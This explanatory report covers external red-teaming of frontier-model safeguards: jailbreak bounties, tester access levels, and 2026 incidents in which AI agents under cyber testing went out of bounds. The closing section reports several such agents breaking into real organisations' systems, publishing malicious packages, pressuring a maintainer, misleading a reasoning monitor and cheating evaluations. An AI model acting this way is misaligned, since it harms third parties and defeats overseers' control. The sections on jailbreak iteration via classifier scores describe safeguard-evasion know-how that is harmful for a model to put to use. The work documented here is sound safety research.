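Soon after GPT-5's release, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media. These claims may concern only the model's own refusals on subjects milder than biological weapons, so they don't necessarily contradict the monitor's results. But they do show that the model's refusal training was a weaker safeguard than people might have expected after 5,000 hours of testing.

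### Four private organisations and GPT-5.6

By the next summer OpenAI was relying more heavily on firms it had worked with before. Four private organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company published the card on 9 July, so the testers had about five weeks, during which OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards in response to their findings.

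The firms concentrated on universal jailbreaks, combining human experts with automated attacks. A bypass counted only if it produced prohibited answers on several examples, under separate grading criteria for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI used this as a first filter, then tried the successful bypasses on longer tests such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, in which a model works through hacking tasks over many steps.

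A bypass that works for one answer may fail on the thirtieth step of a longer task, or make the model perform too poorly to finish it. OpenAI prioritized attacks that still worked in the longer tests, since those would help a real attacker most.

OpenAI says it dealt with all the findings before launch. It also gave the four firms what it called unprecedented access to the internals of its safeguards. But it didn't publish how many hours they worked, how many bypasses they found, or how long each took. It's also unclear whether the fixes stopped whole families of attacks or only the reported examples. UK AISI, which tested the cyber safeguards for the same launch, expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had reported.

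Six weeks earlier, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had recommended that such a report on a safeguard test include the configuration tested, how the testers elicited the attack, and the budget or effort allowed. It warned that too small a budget can make safeguards look stronger than they are, and that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's account of the four firms gives their access and goal but not the effort.

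Security may justify withholding some details, but probably not the number of hours, which would help an attacker very little. OpenAI published FAR.AI's hours and the number of Gray Swan's attempts the year before.

### Prizes for breaking the safeguards

A bounty pays testers for success instead of time. OpenAI launched its first bounty for biological safeguards on the day it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its prohibited biology and chemistry questions. Each attempt had to start from a fresh conversation. A team that needed different prompts for different questions could win $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

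OpenAI kept the same basic design but changed some terms in later rounds:

| Start of applications | Model | Questions to answer | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Not stated in the announcement | $50,000 |

Starting with the GPT-5 round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. This rule makes the contest more realistic, because an attacker who triggers moderation on every question will probably lose the account. Under it, a prompt that produces ten dangerous answers but triggers moderation once might not win. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions from ten to five, which makes the top prize easier to win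 if the questions are equally hard.

OpenAI chooses the participants in these bounties by inviting a vetted list of testers and selecting others from applicants who describe their experience. All participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty mostly covers other problems, such as outsiders hijacking a user's AI agent.

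In July 2026 OpenAI turned the biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. OpenAI didn't say in its announcements whether anyone had won. It may have raised the prize because nobody had got through and it wanted stronger competitors, because somebody had and it wanted more reports like theirs, or because good testers had found better-paid work. The confidentiality rules prevent participants from settling the question publicly.

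Anthropic ran an early bounty to test classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten prohibited questions. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months without finding one. However, the prototype classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product.

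In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version of its classifiers online for a week and let anyone attack it. The challenge had eight levels, with $10,000 for the first person to pass them all and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 conversations and an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, and that May it offered up to $25,000 in a new bounty on its classifiers.

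The public and the invited experts spent a similar number of hours, but they attacked different systems, and the one the public attacked refused far fewer harmless requests. A defence that refuses almost everything is easy to make robust. The result therefore suggests that making a classifier tolerable for ordinary users also makes it easier to break, more than it suggests that the public were better attackers. Even so, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a good result for a defence that anyone could attack.

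### Choosing between the routes

The main trade-offs look roughly like this:

| | Specialist firm | Contracted experts | Public arena | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer pays for | A team's time and methods | Individuals' time | Access to a crowd | Success, plus running costs |
| Main skill | Breaking systems | Judging whether an answer is dangerous | Variety and persistence | Depends on who applies |
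| Volume of reports | Low | Moderate | High | Unpredictable |
| Secrecy | High | High | Harder to keep | High if private |
| Continuity between models | Good if the firm returns | Good if the same people return | Weak | Fair if the programme is permanent |

The reported numbers are hard to compare because they count different things. FAR.AI's three partial vulnerabilities were different ways through the defence, while Gray Swan's 277 reports fell into six groups. A biologist's single submission to OpenAI could contain several conversations that together seemed unsafe. A developer may learn more about where its defence is weak from three well-explained findings than from 277 examples, though the examples are better for retraining a classifier.

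Hiring testers with the right skills is harder than paying for more hours of testing. A professional jailbreaker may get a long, confident answer about a pathogen without realising that it is wrong or already in textbooks. A virologist would notice but might never get past the monitor. OpenAI addressed this problem for GPT-5 by using both experienced attackers and computational biologists, who could combine their bypasses and biological knowledge through a shared chat channel. OpenAI published only combined results for the two groups, so readers can't tell which contributed more.

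At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the 380 hours that OpenAI's 19 biologists spent on GPT-5 would cost $57,000, or $19,000 for each of the three practically useful reports. OpenAI judged that its monitor would have stopped all three, so it might have paid nothing under a bounty that required a complete bypass. But it would have learned much less about where its model was weak.

The bounty moves the risk of unpaid work to the tester. Suppose a specialist thinks she has a 5% chance of winning $25,000 with 40 hours of work. She would earn about $31 an hour on average, but most likely nothing. Doubling the prize to $50,000 raises the average to about $62 an hour, still less than a skilled security consultant might expect. People may therefore enter out of interest or for reputation, and those with the best attacks may have better uses for their time.

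This also makes an unclaimed prize hard to interpret. If nobody wins, the safeguards may be strong or few people may have tried seriously. Anthropic's estimates of participants and hours make its results informative, whereas OpenAI's results are unreported. A developer that runs a bounty should at least record the number of serious attempts, the hours spent and how far the best attempt got.

Private bounties and contracts keep dangerous details secret, and few people would argue for publishing a working bypass of biological weapons safeguards. But secrecy also stops testers in separate programmes from learning from each other, so two companies may each pay to discover the same weakness. An industry body could pass findings between developers without releasing them to the public.

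Testing can carry over from one model to the next through the testers or through the developer's records. OpenAI turned the difficult prompts that PhD-level testers had written for its biology campaigns into a fixed test that it reused. With refusal training alone, the ChatGPT agent release candidate responded safely to 87.9% of them, and GPT-5's main reasoning model to 92.1%. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked.

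These checks catch old faults that return, but a model could block every past jailbreak and still be broken by a new one in an afternoon. Someone has to keep looking for new jailbreaks, ideally someone who knows the system's past weaknesses.

### Can a paid tester be independent?

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses the testers, pays them and decides whether to invite them back. A firm that embarrasses its client may lose the next contract. Even an honest firm might describe a borderline finding slightly more gently or stop looking slightly sooner.

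The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) strengthen the concern. They come from agreements for testing models before release, and they allow the tester to use its work for research and non-commercial publication only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, outputs from models that are not yet public, and anything the tester discovered by using those models.

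The definition of a non-public model covers every version and snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. Red teams often attack early versions, which OpenAI then changes because of what they found. The public may never get the version that failed, so the most interesting result could stay confidential after the product is on sale. In one of the excerpts, most confidentiality obligations lapse after two years, which is several generations of models, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

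OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after this review. But all three reports are mainly about what models can do or how they behave. A firm's own account of breaking a company's misuse safeguards before release would be a better test of whether the review process allows firms to publish unfavorable findings. The contracts for red-teaming firms may also differ from the published excerpts, since OpenAI treats red-teaming as a separate activity.

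OpenAI offers to compensate all its third-party assessors, either directly or with free use of its models, though some decline. The company says that no payment ever depends on the results. This rules out a tester earning more for a clean report, but testers still have an incentive to be asked back. Even a non-profit that refuses the fee has this incentive, because access to unreleased models is valuable to a research group.

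FAR.AI tested two OpenAI products at the company's invitation in 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did well on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Nothing suggests that FAR.AI was lenient with it, but anyone who relies on such a ranking should know which of the ranked companies have worked with the testers.

The best reply to the worry about independence is that testers get better when they return. OpenAI makes this case for the four firms that attacked GPT-5.6, arguing that collaborators who have worked on many launches already know its policy categories and the details of its safeguards. This is plausible, because a newcomer with five weeks could easily spend two of them learning what the classifiers block, while a returning team can begin with the weakest point from last time.

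The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. FAR.AI already had some experience of OpenAI's system when it attacked GPT-5, and it got further than it had with ChatGPT agent, but it also had twice as many hours and was attacking a different product. The private testers found no serious jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra, possibly because OpenAI's defences had improved, its severity criteria were strict, or the firms' methods had become too familiar.

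There is some evidence that testers still criticise the companies that pay them. FAR.AI told OpenAI that the company's main defence for ChatGPT agent could be a single point of failure, and described weaknesses in GPT-5's defences that OpenAI had not finished fixing by launch. OpenAI published both criticisms, which suggests it wanted more than reassurance, although readers see only the criticisms it chose to publish.

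A developer could test how much familiarity helps testers by hiring one returning firm and one new firm for the same launch, with equal hours and access, and publishing what each found. If the new firm finds attacks that the returning firm missed, the developer should rotate its testers. If the returning firm finds much more, repeat contracts are worth the loss of independence. Contracts covering several launches, with the fee agreed in advance, would also make it harder to drop a firm for an unwelcome report. The firm could keep the right to state publicly, in a sentence or two, whether it agrees with the developer's summary of its work.

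## How much testers are allowed to see

Returning testers do well partly because they already know how the safeguards work. A developer can give new testers much of the same knowledge on the first day by sharing its policies, its classifier scores, or a version of the model with some defences switched off. How much it shares affects what the testers find and how far their findings apply to real attackers.

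Specialists usually sort access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access shows them some of the system's inner workings, and white-box access shows them nearly everything, including the model's weights. But definitions vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a helpful-only model as black-box access, because testers still only send prompts and read answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts helpful-only models in a separate category, along with training data and source code. Anyone arranging a test should therefore ask for specific items instead of a level.

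### The ladder of access

Nine kinds of access matter most for safeguard tests. They range roughly from least to most access, though a developer can grant most of them separately.

The lowest level of access is an ordinary account, which testers can use without the developer's help. They see an answer or a refusal, but usually can't tell which layer of safeguards stopped them. A bypass is strong evidence of danger because any customer could have found it too. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety, since the company may have banned the testers after a few dozen attempts. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number of requests can also prevent testers from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics.

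A developer can also set up a private endpoint, an address where testers' software can send requests to a system that behaves like the product. Testers can then automate their attacks on the whole stack before launch. This gives the best estimate of how the product will perform, as long as the developer launches the same configuration. Testers can't see which layer blocked an attack, though, and they can miss faults in the website or app around the model. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI also tested complete products, which exposed mistakes in how OpenAI had configured them.

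Switching off account bans lets testers continue after hundreds of failed attempts. The result measures how well the blocking layers hold without enforcement. It doesn't account for the chance that a real attacker would be banned before succeeding, unless someone counts the flags that would normally lead to a ban.

The developer's policy text sets out what the safeguards should block. Testers can use it to check whether an answer breaks the rules and to look for dangerous help that the rules don't prohibit. Design documents describe the layers and what each one checks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company also gave government testers its records of known vulnerabilities so they could focus on promising areas. Documents describe the system the developer meant to build, so testers still have to attack the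 real one to learn whether it behaves that way.

With live classifier labels, testers can see whether a classifier flagged each attempt. Scores are more useful because they also show how strongly. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a change to a prompt lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.90. An ordinary user would see the same refusal both times, but a tester with the scores would know that the change had helped.

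Seeing live scores can save a tester a huge amount of work. Suppose a bypass needs five improvements, and one attempt in twenty finds the next one. A tester with scores could find them one at a time, in about 100 attempts. A user who learned nothing until all five were in place would need about 3.2 million. Real attackers get more feedback than that, so the true gap is smaller, but scores could still cut months of searching to days. The hours a tester needed with live scores are therefore a poor guide to how long an outsider would take.

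The safety monitor's reasoning is the text it writes before deciding whether to block a request. It can show testers that the monitor made the right decision for a bad reason, such as blocking a harmful request because of one word rather than its overall meaning. An ordinary test would count that as a success, though a slightly different request might get through. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how the monitor decided, so testers have to confirm any suspected weakness by trying to get a request past the monitor.

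Switching off single layers lets testers measure how often the layers fail together. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, the model's refusals alone miss 100 and the monitor alone misses 50. If the two fail independently, about five attacks should get past both. If 40 do, most of the attacks the monitor misses also get past the refusals. A failure in one layer doesn't by itself show that the product is unsafe, because another layer may stop the attack.

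A helpful-only model gives testers a baseline for judging how much a bypass damages the model's answers. OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search. With blocking off, OpenAI reported, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities, so the other safeguards had to stop it. They let through 10.0% at first and none after repairs. Testers can't learn anything about refusals from a helpful-only model, because it doesn't refuse.

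Prototypes let testers attack a defence before it protects a real product, while the developer can still change its basic design. But the results go out of date quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a good deal even in the last 20 business days before release, so testers need to repeat their best attacks on the launch configuration.

The deepest level of access includes the weights of the model and its classifiers. With the weights, testers could calculate which changes to a prompt would lower a classifier's score, instead of finding them by trial and error. They could also retrain the model not to refuse, to see what it can do. These methods would find some faults that prompting misses, but an outside attacker could use them on a closed model only after stealing the weights.

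### What developers have granted

Anthropic and OpenAI published the most detailed accounts of their work with the two government institutes, both on 12 September 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute "non-public tooling and safeguard details". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 adds two cases. The last column of the table covers a Chinese model that US CAISI tested without the developer's help. "Not stated" means no published account mentions the item, so the testers may or may not have had it.

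| Access | Anthropic to both institutes, 2025 | OpenAI to UK AISI, 2025 | OpenAI to four private firms, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI to UK AISI, GPT-5.6 | US CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stack, as in the product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No, CAISI hosted the model |
| Bans switched off | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | No accounts involved |
| Policy text | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, exact wording | No |
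| Design details | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Live classifier output | Scores | Not stated | Labels | Labels | No classifiers |
| Monitor's reasoning | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No monitor |
| Single layers switched off | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Only the model's own refusals to test |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not used |
| Versions still in development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, over several rounds | No |
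| Model weights | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

Anthropic gave its testers a range of configurations, from models with no protection to models with full safeguards, so they could develop an attack on a weakly protected version and then adapt it to better protected ones. In 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI switch off selected parts of its system and built custom configurations in response to the institute's results.

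The GPT-5.6 card describes less access than the 2025 post, but OpenAI may just have written less about it. UK AISI would still have known what it learned about OpenAI's safeguards the year before. The card lists exact policy wording as part of UK AISI's access but not the private firms'. If the firms lacked it, they would have had more trouble finding gaps in the policy, and comparing their results with UK AISI's would be unfair to them.

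The accounts of the four cooperative cases don't mention access to model weights. Developers usually grant much less access than they did in these cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes outside access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define exactly what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose giving more access for larger advances. A minor update might need only black-box access, a significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access, and a step-change would call for white-box access, including direct inspection of the classifiers.

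The European Commission may ask for more access when it uses its own powers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules under which the Commission could examine model weights, the infrastructure that runs them, and anything else the developer's employees can reach. Such rules would at least stop a developer from arguing that its testers need only an ordinary API.

### Testing Chinese models without their developers

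US CAISI can test many Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights. Its testers therefore have full access to the models themselves, but almost no inside information about how the developers built them.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

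CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods more clearly. The testers wrote 30 openly malicious cyber requests. They sent these to each model without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

The testers also gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks, each allowing up to 300 steps to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them. Its refusals apparently depended more on whether a request sounded malicious than on what the work was. If CAISI had stopped at the 30 requests, the safeguards would have looked fairly strong. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

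This comparison puts American products with their classifiers on against a bare model. That is fair for judging misuse, because an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the bare model. It is less fair for judging Z.ai's own service, which might have extra filters. CAISI didn't test that service and warned that testing it might give different results.

CAISI calls its figures a lower bound because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether, which CAISI chose not to do in its tests. The safeguard score therefore shows how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting alone. The capability score matters more for a more determined attacker, because it roughly measures what that attacker could do after removing the refusals.

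Some Chinese models are harder to examine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, and the developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They probably reached it through an outside service, though they don't say so. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

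CAISI's other reports on Chinese models mostly cover the models' capabilities. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

Politics could affect this work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Other researchers can check part of the work by downloading the same weights, but they can't repeat the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests exactly because CAISI keeps its cyber and biology questions private.

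### Whether extra access makes a test unrealistic

Real attackers don't get classifier scores, the monitor's reasoning or immunity from bans. If testers with all three find a bypass in a day, an outsider might need months, so a headline saying the safeguards were broken in a day would exaggerate the danger. OpenAI made this argument about UK AISI's work in 2025, saying that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, but it could see the policy wording, the classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning.

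The usual argument for giving testers privileged access is that it makes up for their limited time. Suppose four testers spend a total of 160 hours over a five-day week attacking a model. After launch, 500 people each spend ten hours attacking it, for a total of 5,000. The testers would have to work about 30 times as efficiently to accomplish as much. Inside information is probably the easiest way to give them that advantage. The alternative is a much longer test, but developers rarely allow even the 20 business days that the European code suggests as a minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

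The average attacker's lack of access also stops helping the developer much once one gifted attacker publishes or sells a universal jailbreak.

Attackers may also know more than developers assume, because documents leak and employees change jobs. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it says is similar to its monitor, so outsiders can study that model to learn about the monitor.

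*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which UK AISI presented on its blog, relies on the same reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one requires the red team to have at least the resources and information of a novice attacker, including information about the safeguards. A novice should then need at least as much effort as the red team to get past the safeguards. The argument is weaker for a well-funded state agency, which may have better attackers than the red team and far more time.

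The argument that extra access makes up for testers' limited time is convincing when the purpose is to find and fix faults, but less so when somebody wants to know how dangerous a product is today or which of two products is safer. If one developer shares its classifier scores and testers bypass its safeguards in five hours, while another provides only ordinary accounts and testers take 20, the second product may well have the weaker safeguards. Publishing those times without describing the testers' access would make the more open developer look worse and give others a reason to share less.

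Testers can get both kinds of evidence by using full access to find a bypass, then trying it from an ordinary account on the launch configuration with bans switched on. If it still works, the inside information affected only how quickly they found it. If it fails, they have found a weakness in one layer that the others currently cover. A separate team with no inside information could attack for the same number of hours to show how much the access helped.

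Counting moderation flags gives a rough idea of how hard it would be for an outsider to develop an attack. UK AISI judged that, by the end of the 2025 work, developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. If developing a bypass set off 600 flags and the company banned accounts after 20, an attacker would lose about 30 accounts. That would be a serious obstacle for most people but a small one for a criminal group that buys accounts in bulk. Account bans also protect only against the development of a bypass, since a finished one might set off no flags.

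Too little access can make safeguards look stronger than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss faults, particularly when their access or resources are limited. Results are most informative when testers bypass a safeguard with very little access, which is bad news for the developer, or when a long, well-informed attack fails, which is good news. Most published results fall between these, and to interpret them a reader needs to know what access the testers had and how many hours they spent.

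### What access costs the developer

A small developer could reasonably start by sharing its policy text and its classifiers' labels and scores, since these already exist and take little work to provide. Custom endpoints and configurations take more engineering. OpenAI did custom work for UK AISI in 2025 and met its team roughly once a week, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers during critical phases. Some of the engineers involved would probably otherwise have been preparing the launch.

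Charnock and colleagues note that developers may also lack staff who know how to protect this kind of access. They suggest a single liaison to manage the evaluation and standard terms to shorten negotiations. It would also help readers if developers published a standard list of the access testers received with the results.

Leaks are a harder problem, because a list of known vulnerabilities or a set of prompts that have beaten the safeguards would help an attacker. Developers also worry that a firm testing several companies' models could unintentionally pass one company's design ideas to another. Even access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may let testers work out details of its architecture.

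*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the dangers of giving outside testers access into seven categories, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They include theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test is over. Google supported the work, which covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. The categories seem likely to apply to government testers too, although an institute that already handles secret material may be better at preventing leaks.

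Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the developer's servers, logging what testers do, giving them accounts that expire, and limiting each person to the information they need. The first three would interfere little with a safeguard test. The last is awkward for red teams, which often can't predict which details will matter. A sensible compromise might be to let testers request any document but read sensitive ones only on the developer's systems.

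Helpful-only models raise the most serious concern, because a dishonest tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could get help that the public version would refuse. Developers can limit the danger by giving these models to only a few people. They can also run the baseline questions themselves and send testers the answers, but the testers would then have to trust the developer's work. Honest testers can also lose control of a powerful model. In 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

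## Keeping the tested model contained

AI companies normally rely on classifiers and monitors to stop a model from attacking real computer systems. Outside testers often work with these safeguards switched off, so they have to keep the model away from other people's systems themselves, and several failed to do so in 2026.

The danger is greatest in cyber tests, where the model works as an agent, running commands and using tools on its own for hours. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests are prone to accidents because they push a model to be persistent and creative in getting around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems, about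 one in 23,500. A tester who looked at a few hundred runs would probably have found none of them.

### The incidents of 2026

The earliest known incident happened in January, but no incident became public until the summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own tests had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outside tester was involved. The news prompted Anthropic to search its records, and other disclosures soon followed.

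| When | What was tested | Safeguards off | What reached the outside world | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hacking ability of an early Claude Opus 4.6, in Irregular's environment | Cyber safeguards | The model broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic, 9 September |
| From April | Hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, in Irregular's environment | Classifiers and monitoring | The models broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, 30 July |
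| Reported to OpenAI on 29 July | Hacking ability of OpenAI models, in Irregular's environment | Reduced, without details | A model broke into a real website | OpenAI, 4 August |
| 25–28 July | Hacking ability of seven models, at UK AISI | Cyber classifiers | Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations | UK AISI, 4 August |
| Not stated | Meta's Muse Spark | Not stated | The model breached an outside company | Meta, August |

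The models in Irregular's environment were told that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gives a slightly different account, saying that the connection was there to make the tests realistic but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Either way, a written list of permitted connections, checked by both companies before the first run, would probably have prevented the incidents.

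Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials to get further into that company's systems. The research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran that test from different points and found that the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. The January model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

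UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted agents to have the tools and conditions a capable human attacker would have. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, nine by Mythos 5 (of its 43 runs) and one by GPT-5.6 Sol (of its 35). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance in several close calls.

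The institute blamed several of its own decisions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It hadn't told the agents to leave real systems alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the task had no solution within its limits. There had also been a warning four days before the runs began, when AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

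Less is public about Meta and Google. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Meta's breach came from a testing error similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI mentions related incidents in Irregular's environment involving other developers, which it does not name, so Meta's may be one of them. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google among developers that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents, but that could mean something other than a failed outside test.

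### Why nobody noticed sooner

UK AISI caught its incident within about three days, when security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The incidents in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for much longer, about three months for the earliest of the April group and seven for the January one. US Rep. Casar's office objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

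That criticism seems fair for the period before July. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of runs that had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads transcripts. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which review that reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. UK AISI's alarm came from network traffic, which doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing.

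Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. UK AISI's follow-up experiments support the revised view. Mythos 5 attacked about as often when researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, against 0–13% for three other models.

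A tester can't count on the next model behaving like the last one. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Precautions for a test

The most useful precaution is to keep the test environment off the internet. Anthropic now asks partners who test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to do this by default. The environment's only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should keep the model's access keys outside the environment. They should also check the configuration before every evaluation. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the 499 people who signed an open letter also calling for disconnection as the starting point.

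Isolation makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up. Testers could recover some of that realism by copying the tools into the environment beforehand. If a test needs a connection, the voluntary practices that US agencies issued in October recommend limiting agents to a strict allowlist of approved destinations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the traffic should pass through a monitored gateway. The practices also recommend single-use infrastructure. This would help with a problem UK AISI found, in which agents in later runs used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. The reuse was dangerous, and it also meant that the runs were no longer independent measurements.

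A model may still escape a sealed environment, as OpenAI's models did through a previously unknown flaw. Before testing starts, Anthropic asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, offline and under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. Partners should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look elsewhere. Testers who invent a company for the exercise should check that nobody owns a website under that name. This check would have removed one cause of the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI incidents.

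Limits on targets belong in the prompt as well as in the network settings. Anthropic recommends stating which systems and actions are allowed, and phrasing limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense to a model that finds a connection, whereas "You do not have internet access" gives it a reason to think the connection is fake. Such instructions help with some models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked authorisation. But *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

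Anthropic asks for an automated monitor that knows the scope of the exercise and continuously checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the limits, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. The US practices suggest placing decoys outside the permitted area, so that any contact with one raises an alarm.

A plan for stopping a run should say who can end it and what happens if the monitor fails. The Australian guidance recommends practising the shutdown and using credentials that expire quickly and that operators can revoke. The US practices call for preserving the environment so that investigators can examine it, and for checking every containment layer before restarting. The January incident suggests that the plan should also include a simple way for the agent to give up.

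The agreement with the developer should also set a deadline for reporting incidents. UK AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, but OpenAI says it learned of its model's part on 3 August, the day before publication. Six days may be reasonable for an investigation, but it's a long time if another partner is running the same model in a similar environment.

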